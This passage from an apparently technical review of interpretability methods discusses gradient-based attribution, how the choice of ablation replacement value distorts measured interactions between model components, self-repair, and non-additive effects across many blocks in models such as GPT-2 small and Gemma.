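The halving corrects double counting. If an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, their product is 180, and setting the input to zero removes all 180. The ordinary gradient predicts a drop of 360 because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and again through the key.

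On a benchmark that scores how well selected circuits preserve a model's performance, GIM averaged 2.13, and the next-best method with results for every task averaged 1.56. The two performed about equally on the benchmark's other measure. The attention correction may not be the main reason for the gain. In a related test on one dataset with Gemma 2 2B, removing it lowered GIM's score from 0.59 to 0.53, while removing the frozen scale lowered it to 0.37 and removing the halving lowered it to 0.09.

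GIM's accuracy also depends on which effect one wants to estimate. Edin and colleagues assume that a change always affects all the interacting attention scores together, and acknowledge that this may be false for some inputs and models. The method improves estimates of joint effects but does not measure the interaction itself. Making the normalization scale constant does not make gradient estimates more accurate in general either, since attribution patching was no more accurate after Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 models.

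Computing a gradient in two states of the model can bring it closer to the mixed difference. To find GPT-2's backup heads, Gong and colleagues compared a gradient score before and after removing the name movers. The comparison reached an AUC of 0.938, almost as high as that of their method based on full ablations.

### What to put in place of a block

The result of every version of the test depends on which values replace the block's own. The usual choices are zero, the block's average value, and its value on another input, which is called resample ablation. These can change the block by very different amounts, although researchers often treat all three as ways of removing a component.

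Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. They used pairs of true and false statements that differ in a single detail, and asked a model whether each was true. For a neuron that carries the answer, the dose is

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ,

where v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and Δ is its value on the other statement minus its value on this one. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between the statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement.

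The table applies the formula to two invented pairs. The neuron's values are 4 and 2 on the first pair, and 3.2 and 2.8 on the second.

| Replacement | Value | Dose, first pair | Dose, second pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 3.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Average over the dataset | 2.9 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Value on an unrelated input | 2.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −15 |

Setting this neuron to zero removes its information about the answer, but it also pushes the neuron well past its value for the opposite answer, by a different amount for each pair.

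In four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the answer. Ahmad and colleagues changed these neurons by several doses and measured how much later parts of the model contributed at each dose. For 68 of 81 later parts, the contribution changed linearly with the dose, at least between −1 and 1. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the contributions at two others with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

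A slope of zero would mean that the later part's effect does not depend on the first neuron, as additivity requires. With any other slope, the measured interaction is proportional to the size of the change, so two studies of the same pair can report different couplings just because they used different ablations. A part's contribution can also change sign: in Gemma 2 9B, one later neuron went from reducing the margin for the correct answers by 2.1 to increasing it by 3.9 as the dose moved further from 1.

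Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair is mostly not a response to damage. They think the later parts always counteract the first neuron, and ablating it only removes that counteracting effect. Changes in the normalization scale explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked. This is much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate for LayerNorm, but replacing a value with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream, whereas deleting it usually does.

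If they are right, moderate and realistic changes can detect most couplings. Detecting a backup that stays inactive until the primary component is gone would require a much larger change. The evidence favours the first view for this one true-or-false task. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads on the Mary and John task followed a straight line, and three did not.

#### Unrealistic values

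An ablation can also create coupling that does not exist on real inputs. Suppose that in the worked example, A and B each hold either (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on every input, equally often. The scale is then always 1 and the blocks are additive, but setting a block to (0, 0) shortens the vector. With both blocks at (1, 1), F is 4. Zeroing either block gives 2.83, and zeroing both gives 0, for a mixed difference of −1.66. Replacing a block with its average has the same effect, because the average is also (0, 0). Only replacing it with a value from another input gives the correct mixed difference of zero.

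Testing with average values can also miss coupling. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(a + b − 10), where a is 0 or 2, and b is 10 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest. If the researcher changes b from 0 to its average, 1, the unit outputs 0 for either value of a, so the mixed difference is zero. If b changes from 0 to 10, as it does on real inputs, the mixed difference is 2.

Values from other inputs are therefore the best default, but they need to differ enough from the originals. In GPT-2 small, when the altered prompt only swapped the two names, most of the interactions in the Mary and John circuit disappeared from the measurements. An inserted value may also be realistic on its own but never occur with the rest of the model's state, for example when half of the network is processing one prompt and half another.

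Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on factual questions, either replacing a layer's output with its output from another prompt or setting it to zero. Of the model's 24 attention and MLP layers, the first MLP layer had the largest effect when its output was replaced but the ninth largest when it was zeroed. Incorrect information from this layer did more harm than no information. In one case, they inserted its output from a prompt about the Cologne Carnival into a prompt about who owns Yahoo! Tech, and the correct answer fell from first place to 95th.

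As a warning sign for unrealistic changes, they also divide the average squared change in the output by twice the output's variance over the prompts. Replacing the output with that of an unrelated prompt would give a value of 1, so a higher value means that the intervention changes the output more than switching to an unrelated prompt would. A value below 1 does not prove that the activations are realistic.

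### Many small couplings

Even if every pair of blocks passes the test, the whole model may not be separable. Eight blocks form 28 pairs, so mixed differences of 0.02 per pair, each well within a tolerance of 0.1, can add up to a change of 0.56 in the output. Some interactions also involve three blocks at once. If F = abc and a, b and c all start at 0, changing any two of them to 1 leaves F at 0, so every pair passes, but changing all three raises F to 1.

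Small effects can also build up with depth. Suppose the other blocks change A's activity by 1% in each of 80 layers. If the changes point in random directions, they add up to about 9%. If they all point the same way, they add up to 80%. If each layer also amplifies the accumulated change by 1%, the total is about 122%.

The best evidence on depth comes from approximation errors, not coupling between blocks. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original 18-layer model and in its linearized replacement, with attention frozen in both. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The differences grew considerably over later layers. The effects diverged more in size than in direction, and the researchers suspect this is because the replacement does not recompute the normalization denominators.

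Errors can also shrink as they pass through later layers. In many models the norm of the residual stream grows with depth, so normalization scales down what early layers wrote unless a later layer amplifies it. There is no general rule for predicting the error at the output from the coupling in one layer.

The tolerance therefore has to apply to the whole model. To check it, one can change each block alone, add up the effects, and compare the sum with the effect of changing all the blocks together. The difference includes every interaction among the blocks, in pairs or larger groups. With eight blocks, this takes ten runs per input: one with no changes, eight with a single block changed, and one with all the blocks changed.

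*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports a large failure of this prediction in GPT-2 small. On the Mary and John task, ablating the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names by about 4.8, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.4. If these effects were additive, ablating all the heads would lower it by about 6.2, but it fell by only 3.7. This is because the other heads raised the logit difference when the circuit was intact but lowered it when the circuit was ablated.
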